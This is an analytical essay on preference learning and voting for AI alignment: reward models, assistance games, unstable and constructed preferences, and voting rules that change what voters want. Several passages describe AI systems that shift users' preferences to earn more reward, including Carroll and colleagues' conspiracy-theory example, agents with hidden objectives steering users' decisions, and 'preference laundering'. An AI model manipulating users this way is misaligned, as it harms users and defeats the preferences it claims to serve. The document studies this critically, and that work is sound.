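In inverse reinforcement learning, developers watch someone act, assume that she is pursuing a goal, and infer the reward function that best explains what she did. Suppose they record a pharmacist answering questions about doses. Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of her choices, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to e^(β × E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the closer she comes to always picking the best option.

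The formula has one utility function for the whole record. If the pharmacist gave frank answers until June and guarded ones afterwards, that function has to fit both. The fit will produce a low β or, equivalently, utilities that barely differ, and a pharmacist who changed her mind will look careless. Observing more behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd possibility that people act to minimise the satisfaction of their preferences. Researchers have to add assumptions about how people err, and one they usually add is that the utility function is fixed.

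A reward model trained for one user avoids combining different people's preferences, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose Ella compares full and refer 200 times. She favours full but sometimes slips, so she picks it in 90 of the first 100 comparisons. Then a friend takes an overdose, Ella changes her mind, and she picks full in only 10 of the next 100. Under the formula, a 90 per cent win rate means that full's score is higher than refer's by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and a 10 per cent win rate means that it is lower by the same amount.

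The standard model ignores the date of each answer, so it fits one gap to all 200 comparisons. The best fit matches the overall win rate of 100 out of 200, which gives a gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Ella was never indifferent, but a developer would read this result as indifference. Averaging is the right way to handle her slips but not her change of mind.

The result also depends on when the developers collected the data. If 150 of the comparisons had come before the overdose and 50 after, Ella would have picked full 140 times out of 200. The fitted gap would be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of a policy she now rejects.

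With three options, the model can even rank first a policy that was never Ella's favourite. Suppose she originally picks full over caution 60 per cent of the time and caution over refer 86 per cent of the time, which fits her 90 per cent preference for full over refer. After the overdose, full and refer swap places. If half the data comes from each period, caution wins about 63 per cent of its comparisons with each rival and gets the highest score, although Ella ranked it second throughout. This is the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in models trained on many raters, but here the voters are Ella before and after the overdose. Training a separate model for each user doesn't remove implicit voting if users' preferences change while the developers are collecting data.

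The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks better suited to someone like Ella, but its standard version assumes that what she wants won't change during the game. The system's task is to satisfy the user's reward function without knowing what it is. It assigns a probability to each possible function and revises the probabilities as the user acts, but it treats the true function as fixed.

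Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that Ella favours full or that she favours refer, and expects her to pick her favourite nine times in ten. Each choice of full multiplies the odds that she favours full by nine, and each choice of refer divides them by nine. If the odds start even and she picks full in 90 of her first 100 choices, they rise to 9⁸⁰ to 1. If she then changes her mind and picks refer nine times in ten, it takes another 100 choices to bring the odds back to even. The more choices she made before changing her mind, the more the assistant needs to see afterwards before it considers her new preference more likely.

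Developers can fix this by having the assistant allow for change. If it assumes a 1 per cent chance that Ella's preference flips between one choice and the next, then past evidence can never push the odds on her next choice above 99 to 1, and three choices of refer in a row are enough to make the odds favour refer. But the assistant will also mistake three slips in a row for a change of mind. The best setting depends on how often people really change, which the developers have to learn from other evidence.

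*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, provides a general formal language for such cases. A Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, describes an agent that moves between states and collects reward from a fixed function. Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ for the person's current reward function. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the state becomes s′ and the reward function becomes θ′ after the system takes action a. The same event can then be good by Ella's reward function from yesterday and bad by her current one.

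Once Ella's reward functions disagree, somebody has to decide which one counts. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, Carroll and colleagues showed that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences revealed in demonstrations, while RLHF favours the judgements people make after an interaction. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every one of the person's reward functions. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often lead to it in practice. Modelling change explicitly therefore removes the false assumption that Ella's preferences are fixed, but leaves open which of her preferences the assistant should serve.

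A written constitution applied by AI feedback relies much less on people's choices. In the best-known version, Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to them, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace those of human raters. A principle for the painkiller question might be that the assistant should give people the information they need to stay safe.

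Ella's slips and her change of mind can't affect these labels, because she doesn't supply any. The model may apply the principles inconsistently, but that is a fault in the model, not a change in what people want. The text stays fixed, as does the authority the developers give it. If most people come to think that frank talk about overdoses is dangerous, the principle remains the same until somebody rewrites it.

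Kanwal and Tran class constitutional methods with voting, as ways of combining values that leave out how values change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more favourable. They think such methods are already directed at principles of good assistance, and that the system must still find out separately what a particular user wants. The two assessments are compatible. A constitution can go out of date, but it involves a smaller claim about people than a reward model does. Developers treat a reward score as an estimate of what Ella wants, so it becomes inaccurate when she changes her mind. A principle is an instruction to the system, so a change in Ella's wants may weaken the case for it but doesn't make it a false description of her.

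### How much accuracy instability costs

For their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people through the survey platform Qualtrics and asked them to complete five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. 1,227 people passed every attention check, but fewer than a third of those completed the three sessions needed to count in the results, and only 132 completed all five. People who return to a survey several times may be more careful than those who drop out, so the study may understate how unstable people's answers usually are.

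Each question described two patients by eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, alcohol consumption before diagnosis and past violent crimes. The six repeated cases varied in difficulty by design. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. An answer counted as changed if it differed from the participant's more common answer to the same case, so the share of changed answers, which was 6 to 20 per cent, could not have exceeded 50 per cent.

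Participants were less consistent when a statistical model of their choices scored the two patients nearly equal, when they took more features into account, and, to a smaller extent, when they spent longer deciding. Keswani and colleagues took this as a sign that the changes weren't just noise. The result for closely matched patients is weak evidence for that, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more reversals when scores are close even if a person's preferences never change. The falling agreement between a person's models from different sessions is better evidence of real change. This decline was statistically clear but weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

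To see how instability affected prediction, the researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the consistency of their fitted models. This produced 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 unstable on both, and about 100 stable on only one. The researchers then trained three types of model. Two were neural networks that learned from one participant at a time, one of them using the Bradley–Terry formula. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on half of the pooled answers from all participants. They tested every model on answers left out of its training.

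For the one-person Bradley–Terry models, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher among people who were unstable on both measures than among people who were stable on both. For the pooled model, the difference was only 5 points. By the measure of damage in step 4, instability seems to have hurt the pooled model less. But the pooled model made more errors than the one-person models in every group, including the most stable one. It had learned what participants in general would say, so it was already bad at predicting people with firm but unusual views, which left less accuracy for instability to reduce.

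The comparison can't settle step 4 in any case. The pooled model differed from the others in its design and its share of the data, as well as in whose answers it used. Keswani and colleagues also scored it on how well it predicted individuals' answers, but a voting rule isn't meant to do that. Chloe's disagreement with the result doesn't make a majority vote on the painkiller policies a failure. A fair test would need to measure success for collective standards, such as how often the winning policy would win again if the same people voted a month later.

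The study offers firmer support for step 3. Keswani and colleagues trained each model on one participant's answers from a single session and tested it on later sessions. Among participants who were unstable on both measures, the models made more errors over time. This rise was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for those trained on the second. These models lost accuracy within about two weeks, even though none of them combined answers from different people. The participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients, and the researchers expect that preferences might change more over longer periods.

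How a developer should respond to the loss is less clear. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, which would be a reason to trust their earlier answers. They may instead have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to trust their later ones. Technical remedies exist for either case, such as giving recent answers more weight or using training methods that tolerate noise. But the wrong remedy could make a model worse, and the record of choices doesn't show which one a person needs. This problem arises even with a single user, so developers can't avoid it by giving up voting.

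### Damage that is shared but unequal

Suppose every method that learns from preferences misrepresents Ella. The defender of voting can then fairly tell a supporter of one-user reward models that both methods have this fault, but Ella still gets an assistant that misrepresents her. The reply works only against someone who uses instability to choose among preference-based methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for all such methods, so telling them that they all have the problem concedes much of their case.

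Step 4 is also false as it stands. After Ella changes her mind, the assistance game that allows for change needs three choices to catch up, while the one that assumes a fixed reward function needs 100. A reward model that its developers never retrain never catches up. If the developers poll Ella and other users every month and apply a majority rule to the new rankings, her new view counts from the next poll. The same change therefore harms some methods much more than others, and voting isn't always the worst affected.

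The differences come from features that developers can add to a vote or leave out. They can record when people answered, ask again at intervals, and state in advance how they will tell a slip from a change of mind. A single vote will track Ella's preferences badly, and so will a personal reward model built from one batch of data. Comparing one old vote with an assistant that keeps learning shows the value of asking again, which is a reason to hold more votes.

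Constructed preferences are a problem for the usual value-learning methods as well as for voting, because those methods assume at least as much about a person as a ballot does. Arrow's framework requires each person to have a complete and consistent ranking, which Dev can't supply because of his gap between refer and full. A reward model's scores also put every option in a single order, and they represent how strongly Dev prefers one option to another, which a ranking doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list ways to relax the assumption of a single complete order for one person, such as keeping separate scores for safety and honesty, or giving each option a range of values. Designers of a vote can likewise let people leave options unranked, although they then need a rule that accepts incomplete ballots.

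The defender can therefore replace step 4 with a more modest claim, that learning from individuals faces the same kinds of instability as voting and has no general advantage in handling them. The Ella example and the kidney study both support this claim. It is enough to answer a critic who recommends personal reward models simply because people change their minds, but combining rankings might still add instability problems that don't arise when a method learns from one person.

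### When the alternative uses no preferences

Step 3 fails if the alternative is one of Baum's predetermined views, or a constitution that developers write without consulting anyone. Such a system doesn't use the public's votes, ratings or choices as evidence of how it should behave, so unstable public preferences can't corrupt its input. The objection is therefore distinctive by the test in step 5 when voting is compared with this alternative. It applies in the same way to Ella's reward model, which also relies on what people prefer.

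Being unaffected by unstable preferences isn't necessarily a merit, however. Developers could make the assistant answer "see a doctor" to every medical question, and no change in public opinion would change that answer. But it would also stay the same when Ben learned that many people who ask at night can't reach a doctor. A method that responds when people change their minds for good reasons has to respond to their views in some way, so it will also be affected by some of their slips and passing moods.

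How much the objection matters here depends on the reason for holding a vote. One of three possible reasons Baum discusses is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This doesn't require their views to last, since voters in ordinary elections have a say even if they later regret their choice. Constructed preferences are more of a threat, because if the survey's wording determined Dev's answer, whoever wrote the survey had much of the say.

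Another reason is that designers may want to avoid making ethical decisions themselves. Baum thinks they can't avoid this even when preferences are stable, because they must still decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to combine the answers. Unstable preferences add further decisions, such as which date's preferences to use and which changes to ignore.

The remaining reason is that many people together may reach better answers than a few designers would. Preference change can strengthen this argument if people have learned something, and weaken it if they have only followed a fashion. But as Baum observes, anyone who argues this way needs an independent standard for what counts as a better answer, and that standard is itself a predetermined view.

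Unstable preferences can affect predetermined views too, because people have to choose them. Baum notes that even moral philosophers struggle to be consistent, and that they have proved some sets of plausible moral intuitions can't be satisfied together. A designer drawn to several such intuitions might choose one theory this year and another the next. Her instability affects the system only when she makes or revises the choice, but because one person or a small team makes it, nobody else's views offset that instability.

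Whether a predetermined goal avoids the problem also depends on what the goal is. If designers build a system to maximise human welfare and define welfare as pleasure and the absence of pain, they can try to measure it without asking what people prefer. But if they define welfare as people getting what they want, they have to find out what Ella wants and decide whether to count what she wanted before or after her friend's overdose. That system has the same difficulty as a reward model, even though its goal is predetermined.

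Many proposals fall between holding a vote and letting designers impose their own view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects can agree on. Under that proposal, Ella's change of mind need not alter the assistant's rules from one week to the next. But someone still has to find out what she and others would accept, either by predicting it or by asking them at a particular time and in particular words. A critic who prefers this proposal to voting because preferences are unstable has to explain why people's judgements about standards would be more stable than their rankings of policies.

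## Comparing voting rules that change what voters want

People's judgements about standards include their judgements about voting rules and, as Arrow warned in 1951, the rule in use may influence those too.

In a simple example, 100 people share an assistant. Its current policy, B, is to send everyone who asks a medical question to a doctor. Under policy A, it would answer in full. At first, 55 people prefer A and 45 prefer B, but 10 opponents of whichever policy is in force will come to prefer it. Under a simple majority rule, the group adopts A. Ten supporters of B get used to full answers, and support for A rises to 65. Under a rule that requires 60 votes to replace the current policy, A falls five votes short and B stays. Ten supporters of A get used to being sent to a doctor, so 55 people now prefer B.

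This need not involve trickery. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes how a policy can change people's decisions through their expectations, their preferences, and what they learn from one another, as well as through material incentives. When people learn from one another, conformity can help a new practice such as vegetarianism become widely accepted.

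A defender of either rule can now point to public opinion, since 65 people want A after majority rule chose it, and 55 want B after the 60-vote rule kept it. The choice of rule made a difference only at the first vote. Swapping the rules afterwards would change nothing, because both choose A with 65 people in favour of it and keep B with only 45 in favour of A.

Let *f* and *g* be two voting rules, and let P(*f*) and P(*g*) be the group's preference profiles after living with each rule's result. If the better rule is the one whose result fits people's preferences, then *f* is better according to P(*f*) and *g* is better according to P(*g*). Deciding between them would require a profile that neither rule had influenced, and the group no longer has such a profile once it has lived with a result.

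A voting rule can create majority support for its own outcome only if it changes enough people's preferences. If living with B had won over just three people, 52 would still prefer A, so the 60-vote rule would have left a majority dissatisfied even after influencing what people want. At least six people have to change their minds before B has a majority.

### Looking for a neutral standard

One reply is to compare the rules using the profile before the vote, when 55 people preferred A. But that counts against the 60-vote rule only if 55 out of 100 is enough to justify a change, which is where the two rules differ. The starting profile wasn't free of influence either. B was already in force, and some of its 45 supporters may have preferred A until B was adopted. If ten of them did, 65 people preferred A at that time, and both rules would have chosen it. The starting profile also records what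 people thought before any of them had tried A.

Another reply is to count only the preferences that would be the same under both rules. In the example, 45 people prefer A whatever happens, 35 prefer B whatever happens, and 20 come to prefer the policy they live with. Without those 20, A has 45 of the 80 votes, or about 56 per cent. A simple majority rule would choose A, but a 60 per cent requirement would keep B, so the two rules still disagree. Leaving out the 20 also ignores people who responded to experience, some of whom may have learned something the others missed.

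Nobody can observe both histories, so the developers would have to estimate who the 20 are. They could give A to a random half of the group and B to the other half, then survey everyone. On average, five people would convert in each direction, leaving 55 in favour of A. This profile seems fairer than P(*f*) or P(*g*), since each policy had the same chance of gaining supporters, but it doesn't show whether 55 votes should be enough.

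The developers could choose between the rules using a standard that doesn't depend on the group's preferences, such as which rule led to fewer overdoses. But then the group's preferences would play no part in the comparison, and whoever picked the standard would have taken what Baum called a predetermined ethical view.

Judging the rules by their own properties is less demanding, because people who disagree about painkillers can still agree that a rule should be hard to manipulate. Simple majority treats A and B alike, whereas the 60-vote rule favours whichever policy is in force, and this holds whatever voters come to prefer. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies resistance to manipulation in a model where the order in which a planner presents the options affects how voters evaluate them. The planner's scope for manipulation depends on the voting rule and on how much the planner knows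 about voters' underlying preferences. Limited knowledge can be enough, but a planner who knows nothing can't safely manipulate rules that meet certain unanimity conditions.

Arrow's worry applies here too, since people who have lived under majority rule may value equal treatment of the options because they are used to it. That would explain how they came to hold this view, but it wouldn't show that the view is wrong. The circularity argument therefore rules out comparing voting rules by how well their results fit the preferences people have afterward, but it doesn't show that the rules can't be compared in other ways.

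Using each rule to decide whether to keep it is less promising. Barberà and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* calls a voting rule self-stable if no alternative would beat it when the group uses that same rule to choose between them, and finds that some groups have no self-stable rule. In the painkiller example, both rules may pass this test if people back the rule that gave them the policy they now prefer. Majority rule would have 65 supporters after A wins. After B stays, only 45 people would want to replace the 60-vote rule, and they would need 60. A later version of the paper argues that only self-stable constitutions will endure. That may correctly predict which rules survive, but a bad rule can survive too.

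### The same circle with one user

The circle can arise even with a single person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Bob would therefore approve of an assistant that always left him alone, and also of one that always showed him conspiracy theories.

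Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to every reward function Bob could come to have. They compare eight objectives a designer might give the assistant.

"Real-time reward" scores each action by Bob's opinion at the time. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 = 20, and converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the assistant does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two reward functions and a permanent shift from one to the other. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the shift if the person's long-run average reward can be higher after it than without it. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective close to real-time reward.

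"Final reward" scores everything by the opinions Bob ends up with. A single step is then enough to justify converting him, because he gives the assistant 100 if converted and 10 if not.

"Initial reward" uses the opinions Bob starts with. This protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him a believer and pull him back if he drifts away. Retraining it later may not help, because by then Bob will ask for the same thing. Serving someone's first preferences can also make him unhappy. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his first ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

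Two further objectives depend on what would happen without the assistant. "Natural shifts reward" scores actions by the opinions Bob would have had anyway, so it gives the assistant no reason to help him reach better ones. "Constrained real-time reward" allows only behaviour that leaves his opinions to develop as they would have without the assistant. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this means doing nothing.

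"Myopic reward" counts only the next step. It can favour clickbait, which gets users' attention now but loses their trust in the system later. "Privileged reward" treats one set of opinions as correct, but someone has to choose that set. Pursuing this reward can also change the person who held those opinions, as Derek's case shows.

The remaining objective starts from the cautious rule, which gives each of the person's reward functions a veto. The rule generalises Richard Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices. Under his test, people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had asked only whether people judge themselves better off afterwards, and Bob's conversion would pass that test. The cautious rule blocks his conversion, but it also blocks everything else the assistant could do except leave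 him alone.

The replies to the voting example therefore have counterparts here. Using the preference profile from before the vote resembles initial reward, counting only preferences that persist under both rules resembles the cautious rule, and applying an outside standard resembles privileged reward. Each has similar problems whether it is applied to one person or a hundred.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would think that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any objective that depends only on the available actions, the ratings and how the ratings change must treat the two cases alike.

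A critic could reply that the descriptions leave out important facts, for example that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant facts in practice. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer already knows every reward function. Even with this advantage, the designer can't tell from the ratings which of Bob's opinions should count.

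Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is harder to apply to the voting example. Leaving Bob alone plausibly counts as doing nothing, but keeping policy B doesn't, because it wins over ten people just as adopting A does. Researchers who measure how much a social media algorithm amplifies some posts have a similar problem. They have compared the algorithm with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and they disagree about which comparison is right.

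### Evidence of influence on users

Recent experiments only partly show whether real assistants change people this much. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which agents with hidden incentives produced short-term, measurable changes in users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. It also cites work by Sabour and colleagues, in which conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about which tactics to use. These results show that agents can influence users, but these agents concealed their aims, and a short-term change in belief does not amount to a lasting preference for one policy over another.

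*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined whether ordinary training rewards replies that might disempower the user, for example by settling a question of values that she had handed over to the assistant. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, write several replies to the same message, and kept the one that a preference model, or reward model, scored highest. Choosing from more replies selects more strongly for what the preference model favours. The preference model sometimes favoured a disempowering reply when a better one was available, but it had no strong tendency to do so. The researchers warned that standard training may still not reduce the risk if people's ratings mostly reflect how satisfied they are at the time. The study provides evidence about what training encourages, but it did not measure how users changed.

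*Tailored to you* (2026) cites similar findings that older personalised systems, such as recommenders, can shape people's preferences and values instead of adapting to them. It describes the evidence for personalised language models as scarce, partly because some earlier studies covered only short periods. The example requires that months of living with one medical policy would win over six in every hundred users, and none of this work shows whether that would happen.

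Learning from one person at a time also carries this risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends this approach but warns of "preference laundering". A system could gradually shift a user's preferences in a commercially or politically useful direction, and would then appear to be serving her own wishes.

### When one person's vote shapes another's preferences

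If Ella chooses frank answers for herself and gets used to them, her own choice has changed what she wants. In a group, other people's choices can do this. Of the 100 people in the example, 20 come to prefer whichever policy the group lives with. If five supporters of A had voted for B, the majority vote would have been tied and B would have stayed, so all 20 would have come to prefer B instead of A.

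Raters can have the same influence through preference-based training, which *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes as involving implicit voting. A rater's comparisons help set the behaviour of an assistant that many other people use, most of whom never rated anything. If the assistant changes what those people want, the rater has made a small contribution to that change.

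Repeated votes give people a reason to use this influence. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that keeping AI systems aligned may require periodically asking affected populations what they prefer, for example by voting, because public attitudes change. Under the 60-vote rule, supporters of A need five more votes. They could reach 65 by arranging a trial of A before the next vote, which would convert ten people. Supporters of B would do better to refuse the trial and wait, since another year of B would reduce support for A to 45. Everyone here votes sincerely, and each side gains by changing other people's rankings, whereas social choice theorists usually worry about voters who misreport their own.

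A planner acting for the whole group could do the same. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) models repeated decisions as a Markov decision process in which each state is a preference profile. The planner's policy assigns an option to each profile, so it works as a voting rule. Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy in this model may begin with an option everybody dislikes, if that will bring people's later preferences into agreement.

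Suppose the planner earns one point in each round for every person whose favourite is the policy in force. Add a policy C, which all 100 people rank last but would come to love after one round. Choosing A earns 55 points in the first round and 65 in each later round, or 185 over three rounds. Choosing C earns nothing in the first round and 100 in each later round, or 200 over three rounds. A planner planning for three or more rounds should therefore impose C, although everyone would rather have A or B. As with Bob, the early loss is worth taking because the people who suffered it will later approve. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) uses a related model but applies the conditions of social choice theory to the planner's reward instead of its policy. Carroll and colleagues think work of this kind mostly ignores the incentive to influence people.

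One person can also try to influence her later preferences, but not her earlier ones. After her friend's overdose, Ella can't change what she wanted before it. Two groups can try to influence each other's preferences at the same time, and through the same assistant. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment that suggests a small intervention might be enough. Researchers added simple automated agents to a network of people, and the agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs. Cooperation rose across the whole network. This was a change in the participants' behaviour, though their preferences may have stayed the same.

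### Voting and other shared institutions

This influence doesn't depend on voting. If a company imposed A without asking anyone, ten people would still come to prefer it after living with it. Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Moral education is meant to make people value fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns are meant to change the wish to smoke. They conclude that no system that structures how people interact is neutral. Voting is therefore no more open to this objection than other ways of setting one policy for everybody, and it at least gives people a say in what will shape them.

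Personal settings are a stronger alternative. If each of the 100 people could choose A or B for herself, 55 would choose A and 45 would choose B. Nobody would have to live with a policy she opposed, and on the assumptions of the example nobody would convert. People would still influence one another by talking, and the company would still influence them by deciding which settings to offer, but one user's choice would no longer decide what another user experiences. So where separate settings are possible, a critic who recommends them does have a distinctive objection to voting. Separate settings aren't always possible, because some uses of an assistant affect other people. If it helps people find out where someone lives, that person is affected whatever settings she has chosen.

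Voting also rewards persuasion, since each convert adds a vote. Knight and Buchanan thought that changing one another's minds was much of the point of democratic discussion, so this is hardly a defect in itself. It becomes one when the winners control how the losers hear about the alternatives, as may happen when people ask an assistant about its own policy. If B is in force, someone who asks whether full answers about painkillers would be dangerous may be told only to see a doctor. Supporters of B would then enter the next vote with an advantage they hadn't won by argument. A government that runs the only broadcaster has a similar advantage at elections, and the usual remedy is to keep holding elections and limit how the winners may use the broadcaster.

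Another response is to make the votes advisory. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences. They recommend AI-assisted methods for exploring what a group thinks and for seeking agreement, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. An advisory vote would give the majority less direct control over what everyone else experiences. But the assistant still has to respond when people ask about painkillers, and whoever decides how it responds will influence what those people want by the next vote.

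## How combining many rankings dampens or magnifies preference change

Even if living with a policy changed nobody's mind, people would still answer differently from one vote to the next. An aggregation rule can make the collective result steadier than any single voter's answers, but it can also turn a small change in a few rankings into a new policy for everybody.

### Independent slips and shared shifts

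Suppose 1,000 voters take part in a larger vote between the same two policies, A (full answers) and B (sending people to a doctor), and 55 per cent favour A. Each voter independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer by mistake. Nobody has changed her view, so these mistakes are pure response noise.

On average, 110 of A's 550 supporters answer B by mistake, and 90 of B's 450 supporters answer A, so the expected vote for A is 530, or 53 per cent. Each answer contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the variance of the count, so the standard deviation is √160, or about 12.6 votes (1.3 percentage points). A loses its majority only if its vote falls more than two standard deviations below 530, so it keeps the majority about 99 per cent of the time, even though one ballot in five is wrong.

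How often a majority survives changes in voters' preferences depends on the size of the group and of the lead. If 55 of 100 voters favour A, A would keep its majority about 73 per cent of the time. If 510 of 1,000 voters favour A, it would keep its majority about 67 per cent of the time.

One person's slips can also cancel out. If Ana answered the same question 11 times, with an independent 20 per cent chance of a slip each time, the majority of her answers would match her real view about 99 per cent of the time. But independent answers are harder to get from one person, who may remember earlier answers or be tired throughout the session.

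Now suppose that a news report about an overdose persuades 60 of A's supporters to favour B. Real support for A drops by six points to 49 per cent, giving B the majority. Even with the slips, B now wins about two out of every three times the vote is held. In the first example, far more people, about 200, mistakenly gave a different answer, but their mistakes largely cancelled because they went in both directions.

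Survey wording can have a similar effect on constructed preferences, since everybody reads the same words. If a frightening description of full answers lowered A's expected vote from 53 to 47 per cent, A would lose about 99 times in 100, and asking more people the same question wouldn't correct the shift.

Even a slight tendency for voters to err in the same direction can undo most of the benefit of having many of them. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors and n is the number of voters, the variance of A's share is (0.16/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). When ρ is 0, the standard deviation is the 1.3 points given above. When ρ is only 0.02, it rises to 5.8 points, almost twice A's expected margin above half, and increasing the number of voters to a million would reduce it only to 5.7.

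The same arithmetic applies to RLHF on pooled raters. With accurate labels, the reward model would score A above B by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With independent errors, the gap shrinks to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, but A still scores higher. A shift shared across raters can reverse the order. Stanford's textbook chapter warns that labels may get worse over long sessions, and cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed through the day as they tired. If many raters tire in the same way, their errors won't cancel.

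This cancelling between people doesn't happen in a system that gives each person her own setting. With one answer from each of the 1,000 users, such a system would give about 200 of them the wrong policy. But the vote nearly always gives A to 450 people who don't want it. Voting makes the group's result more reliable without making the assistant fit each user better. After the news report, separate settings would change for the 60 people who changed their minds, whereas a vote that went to B would change the policy for all 1,000.

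### A change below first place

In a vote between two options, only people who switch sides can affect the result. With three options, people can overturn it without changing their favourite. Put 99 people into three equal groups, who rank the painkiller policies from best to worst:

- First group: full, caution, refer
- Second group: caution, refer, full
- Third group: refer, caution, full

Caution beats both refer and full by 66 votes to 33. Then the third group decides that a hedged half-answer is worse than a frank one, so it keeps refer first but swaps its last two options. Full now beats caution by 66 to 33, while caution still beats refer and refer still beats full. The groups have the same rankings as Ana, Ben and Chloe, and there is a majority cycle instead of a clear winner. A switch by 17 people in the third group would have been enough to cause the cycle, because full already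 had 33 votes against caution and needed only 50 of the 99 to win.

The Borda count also ends up without a winner after the same swap, but its scores change gradually. Counted person by person, they start at 66 for full, 132 for caution and 99 for refer. When 17 people have swapped, the majorities already form a cycle, but caution still leads with 115 points, against 99 for refer and 83 for full. Caution stays ahead until the last of the 33 people swaps, when all three options tie at 99. If the group had counted only first choices, the swap would have made no difference, because each option keeps its 33 first choices.

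RLHF on pooled raters is subject to this effect because, under ideal conditions, it ranks options in Borda order. Before the swap, caution wins two thirds of its comparisons, refer wins half, and full wins one third. Afterwards each option wins half, so the reward model gives all three the same score. As with Ella, a developer could wrongly conclude from the equal scores that the raters are indifferent, although a third of them will get their last choice whichever policy wins.

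If each person had a separate assistant, the swap would change nothing, since each person's favourite is still the same. The third group's new ranking would matter only if the developers withdrew the "refer" option and the group's members had to settle for something else.

It is hard to say how often such cycles occur. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, or one in 18. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) note that with random rankings the risk grows with the number of voters and options. But real people don't rank options at random, and several researchers have argued that cycles are rare in practice. List and colleagues wanted to know what keeps them rare.

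### Answers from different days

A vote normally has a closing date, but developers may collect raters' comparisons over weeks or months. Combining answers from different dates can produce a result that the group would not have reached on any of them. Suppose that three voters choose between X and Y on two days:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y |
| Voter 3 | Y | X |
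| Result | X wins 2–1 | X wins 2–1 |

If the developers combine voter 2's answer from Tuesday with voter 3's from Monday, Y wins by two votes to one. If they combine voter 2's answer from Monday with voter 3's from Tuesday, X wins unanimously. The group was not unanimous on either day and never had a majority for Y.

This can happen because different people make up the majority each day. Voters 1 and 2 support X on Monday, and voters 1 and 3 support it on Tuesday. A single person who prefers X on both days can't produce the reversal, because she gives the same answer whichever day the developers use.

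With three options, combining comparisons from different days can still produce a cycle in one person's record. Suppose a user ranks the policies full, caution, refer on Monday and refer, full, caution on Tuesday. If the developers take her comparison of caution with refer from Monday, refer with full from Tuesday, and full with caution from either day, they will record that she prefers full to caution, caution to refer, and refer to full. This is a cycle, although her ranking was consistent each day. The record is still correct about full and caution, the only pair she ranked the same way on both days.

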